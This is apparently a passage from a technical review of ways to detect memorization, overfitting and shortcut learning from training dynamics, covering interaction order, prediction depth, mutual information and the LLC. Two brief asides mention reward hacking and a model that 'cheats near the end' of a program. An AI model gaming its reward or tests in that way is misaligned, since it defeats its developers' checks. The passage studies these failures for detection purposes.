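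The test closest to real labelling errors uses CIFAR-10N, a version of CIFAR-10 labelled by people. In the set that Bathula and Joshi used, about 40 per cent of the labels were wrong. Of the 100 images that contributed most to the effective rank, 94 were mislabelled, but the score for separating wrong from correct labels across all images was only 0.61. On the same dataset, Sun and colleagues found that raw persistence correlated only weakly with the error rate (0.30), while versions with scale removed reached 0.93 or more. The signs of memorization can therefore appear with human errors as well as random ones, although 40 per cent is a very high error rate.

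A network can learn consistent errors as a pattern, unlike random ones. If annotators often label deer as horses, the network may do the same on new images without having memorized any particular training image. Complexity may not rise as it does for random errors, and the mistake would count as correct when tested against held-out labels from the same annotators.

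## Experiments that count interactions between inputs

Memorizing wrong labels may also raise a network's interaction order, the number of input parts that must be present together to produce one effect. A network can recognize most trucks from a wheel or a windscreen. If a picture of a cat is mislabeled "truck", no such simple feature supports the label, so the network may need to rely on a combination of details found only in that picture.

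### Splitting an output into joint effects

The method divides one input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into n parts. It then runs the network on every version of the input in which some parts are masked, meaning replaced by a neutral value. Let v(T) be the output when only the parts in the set T are visible. The output is usually the log odds of the correct answer, which are 0 when the network gives that answer a probability of one half and 2.2 when it gives 90 per cent. The joint effect of a group S of parts is

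I(S) = sum over all subsets T of S of (−1)^(|S| − |T|) × v(T)

where |S| is the number of parts in S.

Suppose an input has two parts, a and b. The output is 0 when both are masked, 1 when only one of them is visible, and 5 when both are visible. Each part has an effect of 1 on its own, and their joint effect is 5 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 3. The three effects add up to 5, the output for the full input.

The order of an interaction is the number of parts in the group, so the joint effect of a and b has order 2. The formula describes AND interactions, which contribute only when every part is visible. *Two-Phase Dynamics of Interactions Explains the Starting Point* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "raining", "cats", "and" and "dogs", which together push a language model towards the meaning of heavy rain. An OR interaction contributes when at least one part is visible, as when either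 "disappointing" or "uninspiring" marks a film review as negative. If the output is 1 when either word or both are visible, the AND formula needs three effects (1, 1 and −1) to describe it, while a single OR effect of 1 is enough. Researchers divide the output between the two kinds so that the total size of the effects is as small as possible.

For any masked version of the input, the effects that contribute add up to the network's output. This holds algebraically for any function, including an untrained network, so it is not evidence of what a network has learned. Zhang, Ren and Lou (2026), in *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns*, found that only a few effects matter. They divided inputs to image classifiers and language models into ten parts, which gives 2,048 possible effects. On average, between about 10 and 79 of these were large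 enough to count, depending on the model. The 100 largest accounted for 99.7 per cent of the variation in output across the masked versions. This result is partly due to the fitting procedure, which searches for the set of effects with the smallest total size. Zhang, Ren and Lou also acknowledge that AND and OR interactions are only one possible way to describe what a network computes.

### Two phases of training

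Zhang, Lin and colleagues tracked interactions through 512 epochs of training in image classifiers, small language models and a network that recognizes 3D shapes. Before training, most of the interaction strength was at middle orders, because there are more groups of middle size and their random effects add up to more. Ten parts, for example, form 252 groups of five but only 10 groups of one. In the first phase of training, the networks lost their middle- and high-order interactions and strengthened the low-order ones. In the second phase, they added interactions of gradually rising order.

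Zhang, Lin and colleagues placed the start of the second phase at the epoch where the gap between test loss and training loss began to grow. The start of that phase therefore cannot give an earlier warning of overfitting than the gap itself. To test whether interactions can give an earlier warning, researchers would have to date the second phase from the interactions alone.

Test accuracy also kept rising during the second phase, because the networks were learning useful interactions as well as overfitted ones. An alarm at the start of that phase would interrupt training while the networks were still improving.

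Interaction order seems to respond to memorization. When Zhang, Lin and colleagues gave 0.17 per cent of the training examples a wrong label, the networks used interactions of much higher order for those examples than for the others. The measure can thus provide information about individual examples, unlike a single figure for the whole network. A team could track the high-order interactions for each training example and, when they grow, remove the example or stop training. But the ordinary loss is a strong alternative, since it identified random wrong labels almost perfectly in Baygorrea and Gomes's experiments.

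### Why low orders come first

Ren, Zhang and colleagues derived the two phases from a simplified model of training in *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions* (2024). They start with the interactions of the finished network and calculate how strong each would be if the network were noisier. They assume that training steadily reduces the noise in the weights. The formula for I(S) combines 2^k outputs for an interaction of order k, so if each output has noise with variance σ², the interaction has noise with variance 2^k σ². That is 2σ² for a first-order interaction and 1,024σ² for a tenth-order one.

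They then treat learning as a linear regression. At each noise level, the network has the interaction strengths that best reproduce the finished network's outputs despite the noise. The regression shrinks noisy effects, and high-order effects are the noisiest. For a network with only one interaction to learn, of order k, their solution reduces to

strength = final strength / (1 + 4^k σ²)

The table gives the share of its final strength that such an interaction would have reached at three noise levels.

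| Noise level σ² | Order 1 | Order 3 | Order 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 96% | 61% | 9% |
| 0.001 | 99.6% | 94% | 49% |
| 0.0001 | nearly 100% | 99% | 91% |

Low-order interactions are almost fully learned while the noise is still high, and high-order ones are learned more fully as it falls, which explains the second phase. The argument for the first phase, that the network discards its random initial interactions and approaches the solution for a high noise level, is less rigorous.

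The predicted distributions matched the measured ones closely, but Ren and colleagues chose the noise level for each epoch to give the best match and took the target interactions from the finished network. The theory can therefore explain the order of events but not predict when they will happen. It also does not imply that late interactions are mistakes, since a useful high-order interaction would also appear late.

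### Whether high-order interactions carry over to new data

The evidence linking high-order interactions to overfitting comes from separate experiments. In *Randomness of Low-Layer Parameters Determines Confusing Samples in Terms of Interaction Representations*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) averaged each interaction's effect over training examples and over test examples, then compared the two sets of averages using the Jaccard similarity. To calculate it, they took the smaller and larger average for each interaction, then divided the sum of the smaller values by the sum of the larger ones. If two interactions have average effects of 2 and 1 on training data and 1 and 1 on test data, the similarity is (1 + 1)/(2 + 1) = 2/3. In three image classifiers and one small language model, the similarity fell as the order rose.

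Measurement noise could explain part of the fall. Ren and colleagues warn that a little noise in the output can greatly change the estimated interactions, especially high-order ones. These changes would lower the similarity even if the network used the same interactions on both sets of data. Comparing two halves of the training set would show how much of the fall comes from noise.

In a different test, Zhang, Ren and Lou trained two copies of an image classifier on separate halves of a dataset and counted an interaction as generalizable if both copies had it with the same sign. By this standard, more than 70 per cent of the first-order effects were generalizable, compared with about 33 per cent of the sixth-order effects. Because about a third of the sixth-order effects were still generalizable, high order alone is a poor sign of failure. *Revisiting Generalization Power of a DNN in Terms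 of Symbolic Interactions* (2025) similarly describes the link between order and generalization as a general trend that does not determine whether a particular interaction will generalize.

The 2025 test also showed that as a network overfitted, high-order interactions with opposing effects appeared on only some examples, which Zhang, Cheng and colleagues call confusing samples. An average over a few randomly chosen examples could therefore miss the change. Many confusing samples were also high-loss samples, but the two sets did not match exactly. Networks with similar accuracy had entirely different confusing samples if the weights in their lower layers differed, so a list from one run would be of little use in the next.

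### Fine-tuned language models

In May 2026, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) applied the same approach to larger models in *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs*. They used supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains an existing model further on example answers, on open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The training data were legal questions, general instructions and Reddit comments labeled by emotion. The models lost many high-order interactions within roughly the first 1,000 steps. After that, they lost few but gained many new ones as the gap between training and test loss widened.

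Zhang, Cheng and colleagues describe the early loss of interactions as the removal of noise and the later gains as overfitting, based on two checks. The first tests whether a model with a different design, fine-tuned on the same data, has the same interaction with the same sign. The second measures how far the effects cancel out, by dividing the net effect by the total size of the effects. Effects of +3 and −2.9, for example, have a ratio of 0.1/5.9, or about 0.02. The interactions that disappeared scored close to zero on both checks. The other model usually shared more than half of the total strength of the surviving interactions. Predictions based only on the surviving interactions also had a lower test loss than predictions based only on those that disappeared or arrived late.

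Lou, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference*, found a similar pattern in models they had not fine-tuned. The interactions that two models shared involved fewer words and cancelled each other out less than those found in only one model. However, agreement between models doesn't guarantee correctness, because two models trained on the same data can learn the same shortcut. A skill that only one model has learned would also count as noise.

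The fine-tuning study proposes interactions as a signal for early stopping. Its models trained for 30 epochs, long enough to make overfitting likely. At 64 examples per step, 1,000 steps cover 64,000 examples, slightly more than one pass through the dataset of about 58,000 Reddit comments. On that dataset, a rule to stop after one epoch would have ended training at about the same point, with no need to compute interactions. The study reports neither a false alarm rate nor a comparison with stopping at the lowest validation loss (the loss on held-out data).

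### The choice of mask

All these results depend on what replaces a masked part. Zhang, Lin and colleagues used zeros for image features, a special mask token for text and average values for 3D shapes. In the example with parts a and b, suppose a different replacement raises the output for the fully masked input from 0 to 1 and leaves the other outputs unchanged. The separate effects of a and b fall to 0 and their joint effect rises to 4. The network now appears to rely entirely on a second-order interaction, although its output for the unmasked input is still 5.

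Masked inputs are also unlike anything in the training data. A network's output on them can drift between checkpoints while its behaviour on real inputs stays the same, and the drift would look like a change in complexity.

Supporters of the method reply that the interactions are too regular to be an artefact of masking. For example, in a network trained to detect eyeglasses in photographs of faces, Zhang, Ren and Lou found that a list of 100 common interactions covered, on average, 83 per cent of the large interactions in a photograph. This is good evidence that the interactions recur under one kind of mask, but testing the objection would require repeating the measurement with several kinds.

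Small changes to a prompt can also change the interactions. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, made trivial edits to multiple-choice prompts, such as changing "Answers" to "ANSWERS". They called an interaction unstable if its effect changed sign, more than doubled or fell by more than half. In their case studies, 60 to 80 per cent of the large interactions were unstable even when the model's answer stayed the same, and high-order interactions were generally the most sensitive. Qin and colleagues take this as evidence of hidden unreliability in the models. It also complicates monitoring, because a difference between two checkpoints is hard to interpret unless it is larger than the difference caused by reformatting the prompt.

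### Cost and the selection of words

Computing the interactions for an input with ten parts requires 2^10 = 1,024 runs of the network, and an input with 20 parts requires more than a million. In the fine-tuning study, this took 30 to 50 seconds per example. At that rate, 100 examples would take 50 to 83 minutes at every checkpoint, whereas a validation loss needs only one run per example. Faster approximate methods assume that few interactions are large. That assumption could become less accurate just when a network is gaining many new ones.

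Researchers limit the computation by analysing about ten words or image patches and leaving the rest visible. Zhang, Lin and colleagues chose ten patches at random from the central part of each image, while Zhang, Ren and Lou chose the ten with the strongest activations. This selection can make interactions look simpler than they are. If two selected words interact with a third word that is always visible, the method records an interaction of order 2 instead of 3.

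Zhang, Cheng and colleagues reply that fewer than ten pieces of text are often enough to explain a language model's prediction. However, they analysed only the first token (word or word fragment) of each response, so their analysis might miss a model that starts a program normally and cheats near the end.

### Tasks that need many inputs at once

Some correct solutions require high-order interactions. One example is a network that correctly outputs 1 when an odd number of three switches are on and 0 otherwise. If all three are on and masking a switch turns it off, the AND formula gives each switch an effect of 1, each pair an effect of −2 and the group of three an effect of 4. These effects sum to 1 and their absolute values sum to 13, so the ratio used in the fine-tuning study is only 0.08. A correct solution would therefore show both supposed signs of noise, high order and strong cancellation.

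Shortcuts could cause the opposite error. The metal token on the X-ray scans could act as a first-order interaction, and it would count as generalizable because it also appears in test scans from the same hospitals. In modular addition, interaction order can't distinguish a memorized table from the general rule, because both need the two numbers together and so have a highest order of 2.

Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks*, changed the training loss to make networks favour interactions of particular orders. Networks that favoured low orders generalized better and were harder to fool with deliberately altered inputs, while those that favoured high orders fitted the training data and modelled structure better. Limiting interaction order could therefore remove abilities that some tasks need.

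That study also defines order differently, as the number of other parts visible when two parts interact. By this definition, interactions were strong at low and high orders and weak in between. This pattern was present by epoch 10 and stayed stable, with no second phase of rising order. The two results need not conflict, because if a network had only two-part interactions, the first definition would place all of them at order 2, while the second would show the same strength at every order. A team would have to choose one definition before training and keep to it.

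### Independent tests

Almost all the evidence for the two phases comes from one group. Quanshi Zhang of Shanghai Jiao Tong University is an author of both 2024 papers, the 2025 test of generalization and the 2026 fine-tuning study. Qin and colleagues work at Tongji University, but their corresponding author, Wen Shen, has published with Zhang, and their experiments concern prompts rather than training. *Mesoscopic learning dynamics of extensive-width neural networks* (2026) describes higher-order modes that develop after first- and second-order ones, but it uses a different measure, so it does not replicate the result.

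None of these studies measured whether interaction order gives an earlier warning than validation loss, or by how much. In the published curves, interaction order rises at about the same time as the gap between training and test loss, and a team that can plot this gap already has a warning that takes less computation.

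## Experiments with planted shortcuts: simple features learned early

A network that relies on a shortcut, such as the metal token on the X-ray scans, should be less complex than its task requires, so the alarm has to trigger when measured complexity is low, not when it rises. Researchers test this by planting a shortcut, such as a white patch that marks one class, and comparing networks trained with and without it. For the same reason, researchers treat unusually low reasoning effort as a possible sign of reward hacking.

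### Low-order statistics come first

Simplicity bias is the tendency of networks to learn simple patterns before complex ones. In one version of it, the patterns are statistics of the training data. The simplest statistic is the mean, such as the average brightness of each pixel in pictures of ships. The covariance describes how pairs of pixels vary together, and higher-order statistics involve three or more pixels at once.

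Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2023), in *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, trained the same image-recognition network on CIFAR-10 and on three artificial copies of it. The crudest copy consisted of random images with the right means and covariances for each class. Image generators of increasing quality produced the other two. For about the first 50 steps, the network trained on the crudest copy did as well on real images as the one trained on CIFAR-10, so the real images were at first no more useful for training than their means and covariances. The networks trained on the better copies did as well for about 1,000 and 2,000 steps.

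Equal accuracy is indirect evidence, because two networks can reach it using different features. In *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024) therefore reversed the design, training networks on real images and testing them on edited ones, such as a picture of a truck whose mean and covariance matched those of birds. After 1,024 of 65,536 training steps, one type of network assigned more than 40 per cent of such images to the class they were edited to match, compared with 10 per cent expected by chance. By the end of training, the figure was often below chance.

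Experiments on text give a similar result. Belrose and colleagues found that language models first fitted artificial text that matched the single-token frequencies of real text, then text that matched its frequencies of token pairs. In *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers*, Rende, Gerace and colleagues (2024) tested a transformer on artificial versions of Wikipedia text that kept only interactions among a limited number of tokens. Its loss on the simplest versions stopped improving after about 60 epochs, while its loss on the more complex ones kept falling. The order is not always this clear, and in masked language models a simple strategy can compete with a more complex one.

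Since healthy networks also start out simple, an alarm needs to detect complexity that stays low, or that is too low for the task.

### Simple patterns and frequent patterns

Biderman and colleagues call this research a promising foundation for a theory, but they ask whether the bias is towards simplicity. Networks may just learn whatever occurs most often in the data, and frequent patterns may happen to be easy to describe with low-order statistics. If so, a network could learn a complex but common shortcut early without any complexity measure being unusually low, and monitoring for low complexity would miss it.

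A theorem in Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues (2023), *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias*, includes both frequency and strength. For a two-layer network early in training, the contributions of two features to the output grow in proportion to

real feature: images in the class × strength²

shortcut: (images in the class with the shortcut − images in the other class with it) × strength²

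Suppose a training set has 500 waterbirds, 475 of them photographed over water, and 25 landbirds photographed over water. If the bird and the background are equally strong signals, the bird's contribution grows slightly faster than the background's, in a ratio of 500 to 450. If the background is twice as strong, its contribution grows 3.6 times as fast as the bird's (1,800 to 500).

Experimental evidence also suggests that frequency itself matters. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that a network learned a shortcut more easily when the shortcut was more strongly correlated with the label. To test simplicity separately, researchers need two features that predict the label equally well but differ in difficulty.

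### Prediction depth

Murali, Puli and colleagues (2023) ran such a test in *Beyond Distribution Shift*. They measured difficulty using prediction depth, which Baldock and colleagues introduced in 2021.

1. Pass a set of labelled training images through the network and store their activations at each layer.
2. Pass a new image through the network. At each layer, find the stored images with the most similar activations and let their labels vote.
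3. Find the earliest layer from which the vote no longer changes. That layer is the image's prediction depth.

If the votes at six successive layers are horse, deer, horse, deer, deer and deer, the depth is 4. If the network can classify an image from a white patch, the vote might settle at layer 1.

Murali and colleagues built images like dominoes, with one picture above another. The pictures came from MNIST digits, Fashion-MNIST clothing, Kuzushiji-MNIST Japanese characters and CIFAR-10 photographs, with two classes from each. In training, both halves predicted the label perfectly, but the network was meant to learn from the bottom half, and the top half was the shortcut. After training, they blanked the top half to see whether the network had learned to use the bottom one.

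| Shortcut (mean depth) | Real task (mean depth) | Accuracy without the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (6.8) | Fashion-MNIST (3.9) | 99% |
| MNIST (2.2) | Fashion-MNIST (3.9) | 51% |
| CIFAR-10 (6.8) | Kuzushiji-MNIST (5.0) | 98% |
| MNIST (2.2) | Kuzushiji-MNIST (5.0) | 50% |
| CIFAR-10 (6.8) | MNIST (2.2) | 99.5% |
| Kuzushiji-MNIST with a white patch (1.1) | MNIST (2.2) | 69% |

Accuracy on held-out images that still had the shortcut was about 99 per cent or higher in all six cases, so it did not reveal the failures. When the shortcut was harder than the task, the network did not rely on it. When the shortcut was easier, accuracy without the shortcut fell to chance in two cases. In the last row, this accuracy varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points.

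Murali and colleagues conclude that a shortcut does harm only if it is easier to learn than the real feature. Both halves predicted the label equally well, so reliability cannot explain which one the network used. The result supports a bias towards simplicity, although the strokes in MNIST digits might also recur more often than the details of clothing. The claim about harm is also partly a matter of definition, because they define a shortcut as harmful if breaking its link with the label makes the label harder to predict. The dominoes are therefore the real test of whether such shortcuts reduce accuracy. The two depths differ by at least 1.1 in all six pairs, so the experiments don't show what happens when the shortcut and the task are about equally hard.

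The effect also depends on the network. In one example, a white patch appears in the left or right corner of the image depending on whether the digit is even or odd. An ordinary network can use this shortcut, but a network that processes each part of the image without regard to its position cannot.

### Shallow predictions in medical images

In another experiment, Murali and colleagues added a patch whose position indicated the class of each Kuzushiji-MNIST character. The mean depth was 1.1 with the patch and 5.3 without it. On images without the patch, the network trained with it was right about 8 per cent of the time, compared with 98 per cent for the network trained without it.

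Murali and colleagues then built a chest X-ray dataset in which 90 per cent of the pneumonia images came from one collection and 90 per cent of the healthy images came from another. The network settled many of its predictions within the first four layers. Grad-CAM, which identifies the image regions that most influence an output, highlighted areas outside the lungs.

In a third case, nobody had planted the shortcut. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, so a network can infer the diagnosis from a drain on the scan. The network scored 0.94 at separating patients with a collapsed lung from healthy ones when the sick patients had a drain, and 0.74 when they did not (0.5 is chance). The number of images whose predictions settled at a given layer peaked at layers 4 and 40, and both peaks were visible after the first epoch. In the other datasets with shortcuts, a peak at an early layer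 was visible by the second epoch.

The peak appears early in training, but not necessarily before the failure. Murali and colleagues did not measure when the network began to rely on the drain, so their result does not show how much warning the peak gives, if any. The network was probably already using the shortcut when the peak appeared. Unlike held-out accuracy, though, the peak can reveal that the network is using a shortcut, and it does not require a list of possible shortcuts or data from another hospital.

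The way they handle partly trained networks could also produce false alarms. If the vote at a layer is nearly tied, they treat the image's depth as undefined. Difficult images mostly start out undefined and move to the later layers as training continues. Early in a healthy run, the images with a defined depth may therefore be mostly easy ones. A team would have to compare its run with healthy runs at the same epoch, and the main experiments give no false alarm rate that it could use to set a threshold.

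Looking only at early layers may also miss part of the damage caused by a shortcut. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, trained some blocks of layers on clean images and others on images with a planted shortcut, then measured how much each block added to the error on clean images. No single block accounted for the whole error. Early layers added to the error mostly by encoding the shortcut, and later layers by losing the features needed for the real task. The pattern varied with the dataset and the type of network, so a rule based on one layer may not work for another type of network.

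### Mutual information between image and representation

*Monitoring Shortcut Learning using Mutual Information* (Adnan, Ioannou and colleagues, 2022) proposed measuring mutual information, which is how much a network's internal representation reveals about its input. Unlike prediction depth, which Murali and colleagues published their work on a year later, this measure does not refer to layers. If half of all images have a patch, a representation that records only whether the patch is present holds 1 bit of information about the image, while one that records only which of ten equally common digits the image shows holds log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. A network that switches to a shortcut can discard the rest of the image, so the mutual information should fall.

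Adnan and colleagues trained networks to separate even from odd MNIST digits, with a white patch on every even digit. Mutual information rose and then fell sharply, and the loss on clean images began to rise after the fall started. This suggests that the fall could give some advance warning, but they did not build an alarm from it or measure the delay over repeated runs.

The signal was much weaker when the shortcut was less reliable. With the patch on 80 to 90 per cent of even digits, mutual information did not fall significantly, though it ended lower for more reliable shortcuts. Many real shortcuts are also imperfect. In a set of face photographs where hair colour predicted the label, mutual information ended lower than in a comparison run without the shortcut, but a team monitoring a single run would not have that comparison.

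Mutual information is hard to estimate for large inputs, so Adnan and colleagues studied infinitely wide networks, for which they could calculate an upper bound. Most of the measurements they describe used at most 1,000 training images. They cite the theory that networks compress their inputs in the last phase of ordinary training, though researchers dispute how generally this holds. If networks that learn no shortcut also compress their inputs, a fall in mutual information does not by itself show that a network has learned one.

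### Separating examples by early output

Yang and colleagues use the early effect of a shortcut to find the examples that lack it, without measuring complexity. If most waterbirds appear over water, the network's output moves towards the correct label faster for those images than for waterbirds over land. Their method, Spare, groups the images in each class by the network's output after one or two epochs, then samples the smaller groups more often for the rest of training.

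The benefit is clearest for the group on which a network does worst, such as waterbirds over land.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Spare |
|---|---|---|
| Digits with colour as the shortcut | 0% | 83% |
| Birds with background as the shortcut | 63% | 92% |
| Faces with gender as a shortcut for hair colour | 48% | 90% |
| Cars with two shortcuts | 28% | 77% |

The theory also explains why training for longer may not help the network learn the real feature. Each feature has a noise-to-signal ratio, which is lower for features that are easier to learn. Once the simple early phase of training ends, the real feature's contribution to the output on typical images is at most about √2 times the shortcut's ratio divided by the real feature's ratio. If the shortcut's ratio is a tenth of the real feature's, the bound is 0.14, on a scale where the correct output is 1 or −1. The network already fits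 those images, so further training on them does little to make it learn the real feature.

Other papers disagree on how long the effect lasts. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) proves that in a simplified setting the shortcut eventually suppresses the real feature. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) reports that a network trained on coloured digits learned the colour quickly but later came to rely mainly on the digit. An alarm triggered when the network first learned the colour would have led a team to interrupt a run that was going to improve. The same paper reports that smaller training batches, which make the updates noisier, reduced reliance on the shortcut.

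Yang and colleagues chose the epoch for grouping using validation images labelled by group, which requires knowing the shortcut. For a set of ImageNet photographs with no known shortcut, they instead inspected the groups at a few early epochs. They found that the network associated green leaves with insects and misclassified many frogs. However, this kind of method can also find groups in data without a shortcut. Some insects are easier to recognize than others, for example, so a person still has to decide whether the difference between two groups reflects a shortcut.

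### A forecast with healthy runs included

*Prospective Prediction of OOD Degradation from Source-Side Training Dynamics* (Monin, 2026) came closer to a real early-warning test. Small networks learned to tell the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, with a coloured pixel in the corner that revealed the answer. In many runs, accuracy with and without the pixel rose together at first, then a gap opened. Monin defined the onset as the start of a lasting gap of more than 5 percentage points. One pixel is a weak signal, which may explain why these networks did not rely on it from the start.

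The predictor used nine quantities from the last 100 training steps, including the loss, the size of the weights and the network's confidence, to predict whether onset would come within the next 200 steps. It was tested on an equal mix of windows close to onset and further from it, and was right for 74 per cent of them in new runs from the same batch and 71 to 72 per cent in two independent batches. A predictor given only the training step did no better than chance.

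Monin also checked 100 runs in which no lasting gap appeared. The predictor gave a warning in about 3 per cent of the windows in these runs on average, compared with 75 to 82 per cent when it used only current values instead of recent history. A full run of 12,000 steps contains about 11,700 windows, so even the lower rate would produce about 350 false warnings per run on average. These could be concentrated in a few runs or spread over most of them, so the 3 per cent figure doesn't show how many runs a team would stop by mistake if it stopped at the first warning.

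Monin also made the task easier by excluding runs that failed too soon to provide 500 steps of earlier data, which are the runs where a shortcut takes hold fastest. On a different type of network, the predictor's accuracy fell to 58 per cent, or to 65 per cent when it used only confidence and the related entropy of the predictions. All the test runs of that type developed the gap, so those runs cannot be used to measure the false alarm rate. None of the nine inputs measures learned complexity, so a complexity measure would be worth computing only if it improved on this predictor.

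### Language models and rebuilt shortcuts

*Confidence Without Cause* (2026) tested whether the activations of fully trained language models reveal sensitivity to shortcuts in physics problems before the model writes an answer. A simple classifier trained on the activations scored 0.76 (chance is 0.5), while one that used only the words of the prompt scored 0.65. The first classifier still scored 0.74 after the researchers removed the part of the activations that reflected whether the model would answer correctly. The activations therefore contain more than a measure of difficulty, but the test does not show when the sensitivity arose in training or whether complexity was low.

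A detector can also miss a shortcut that remains after developers try to remove it. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, penalized an image network for relying on the direction in its activations that encoded the background. When they kept that direction fixed, the network encoded the background along a different one, which a detector built for the original direction can miss. Refitted detectors recovered the unwanted information in most of their settings, so an old detector's failure to find a shortcut does not prove that the shortcut is gone.

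### Easy tasks without a shortcut

A low reading may only mean that the task is easy. MNIST digits, for example, have a mean depth of 2.2. They are a shortcut in domino images that place them above a picture of clothing, and the network fails without them. But they are the real task when placed below a CIFAR-10 photograph, and the network is then right 99.5 per cent of the time. An alarm for depths below 3 would probably go off for both networks, because both classify the same digits.

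Prediction depth therefore needs a reference for how hard the task should be. For the Japanese characters, Murali and colleagues got this reference by training a second network on images without the patch. Most teams that have such clean images could test their network on them instead of measuring prediction depth. For the X-rays, the reference was that radiologists find the diagnoses difficult. A low prediction depth is then reasonable grounds for suspecting a shortcut, but the network might be using a valid sign of disease that people overlook.

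The reference also changes with model size, so a depth that is normal for one model may be suspicious for a larger or smaller one. *Spurious Correlations and Where to Find Them* (2023) reports that a network of fixed capacity relied more on shortcuts as the real task became harder, while larger networks were more robust on the same task.

Easy features can cause harm even when they are legitimate. According to *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022), networks can perform worse on some groups than others even when the data are balanced and contain no obvious shortcut, because some groups are harder for the model to learn. A large difference in depth between groups could then point to a real problem that removing a shortcut would not fix.

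After a low reading, someone has to find out what the network is using. Murali and colleagues used Grad-CAM for this, but Adnan and colleagues cite evidence that such explanations are ineffective at revealing unsuspected shortcuts. A newer method for audio did better in a small test. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) planted five misleading sounds in training data, and networks learned four of them as shortcuts. The method clearly identified three and described the fourth, wind, only as a continuous sound. It raised no false alarms for the networks that had not learned a shortcut.

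## Observations of language models during training

Researchers can train hundreds of small networks to test an alarm, but training that many large language models would take too much computation. Researchers instead usually compute a complexity measure on checkpoints from one or a few runs and look for other changes at the same steps. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) describes this approach, developmental interpretability, as the study of how a model's internal mechanisms form, evolve and stabilize during training. Researchers more often study how a finished model computes its answers. Kendiukhov compares the developmental approach to embryology and the more common one to anatomy, and argues that following a model's development would let developers step in before unsafe behaviour forms.

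Most of the training runs that researchers have followed this way had no failures. Such runs can show whether a measure changes regularly and what else changes with it, but not whether it would detect a failure.

### The LLC in two small transformers

Hoogland and colleagues trained two transformers and estimated the LLC throughout training. The first was a two-layer language model with about 3 million parameters, trained to predict the next token of ordinary text. The second had about 50,000 parameters and solved regression problems. Each input was a list of example pairs that followed a hidden linear rule, and the model had to work out the rule from the examples to predict the next value. Using earlier parts of the input in this way is called in-context learning.

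To estimate the LLC at a checkpoint, they started from its weights and took many small random steps. Each step combined a move towards lower loss, a pull back towards the checkpoint and some random noise. For the language model they ran 20 such chains of 200 steps, which gave 4,000 nearby settings of the weights per checkpoint. The estimate is then

LLC ≈ 21.7 × (average loss of the samples − loss of the checkpoint)

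where 21.7 is 100 / ln 100 and 100 is the number of text sequences in each batch. If a checkpoint had a loss of 3.5 and its samples averaged 4.5, the estimate would be 21.7. If the samples averaged only 3.7, it would be 4.3, because many nearby settings would work almost as well.

The sampling needs careful tuning. If the pull towards the checkpoint is too weak, a chain can move to weights with a lower loss, which makes the estimate too low or even negative. Settings that work at the end of training can also fail earlier. Hoogland and colleagues chose the settings for the regression model using final checkpoints and then checked them on some earlier ones, but a team in the middle of a run has no final checkpoint to tune on.

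They used plateaus in the LLC curve to divide training into stages. To find the plateaus, they smoothed the curve and marked the points where its slope against the logarithm of training time was close to zero. The language model's training had five stages.

| Stage | Steps | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0 to 900 | The model learned which token tends to follow the current one |
| LM2 | 900 to 6,500 | It began to use token positions and learned common sequences of three or four tokens |
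| LM3 | 6,500 to 8,500 | Previous-token heads began to form |
| LM4 | 8,500 to 17,000 | Induction heads formed and in-context learning improved |
| LM5 | after 17,000 | No significant change in the metrics tested |

In LM1 the model learned pairs such as "te" and "ll", which together make "tell". By the end of LM4 it could reuse text from earlier in a passage. In one about a family called Dursley, for example, it predicted the pieces of the name much better after the first mention.

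Hoogland and colleagues first located the boundaries between stages, then searched for changes in structure and behaviour that coincided with them. A search over many metrics can find a match by chance. The stages themselves are unlikely to be an accident of one run, because the first four appeared in all five runs with different random seeds. The last stage was less consistent and split further in three of the five runs.

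The LLC turned downwards at about step 6,500, some 2,000 steps before the stage in which induction heads formed. A team would have had less warning than that, because the smoothing uses checkpoints on both sides of each point, which delays recognition of the turn. The team also could not have told from the curve which skill was coming. The previous-token heads also began to strengthen during LM3, and Howe's forecasts of induction heads used a score that measures those heads directly and takes far less computation than the LLC.

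### The same change with different meanings

The LLC fell during LM3, while the language model was building part of the circuit for in-context learning. In the regression model, the LLC rose between steps 1,000 and 40,000, while in-context learning appeared. The LLC can therefore rise or fall as a model learns a useful skill.

The regression model later developed something closer to a hidden failure. Between steps 40,000 and 320,000, it kept improving on typical inputs but got worse at in-context learning when the input values were unusually large. The LLC fell markedly over the same period. Many weights in the final normalization layer went to zero, and the model's predictions came to depend on only a handful of dimensions. Hoogland and colleagues suggest that the zeroed weights explain part of the fall, because changes to many other weights no longer affected the output.

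This is useful evidence that the LLC can reflect a change that average performance hides. However, a team that had learned from the language model to associate a falling LLC with a new skill would have drawn the wrong conclusion. Testing the regression model on large inputs would have shown the problem directly, if someone had thought to do so.

The trace and largest eigenvalues of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, summarize how sharply the loss curves. In the regression model, these statistics showed only one of the four stage boundaries. The curvature began to fall at about step 20,000, while the LLC was still rising, and began to rise again at about step 120,000. Such statistics largely miss the nearly flat directions that affect the LLC, because the largest eigenvalues dominate them. The loss itself clearly showed two of the four boundaries, one more than the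 Hessian statistics, so the LLC's advantage over the loss is limited to the other two.

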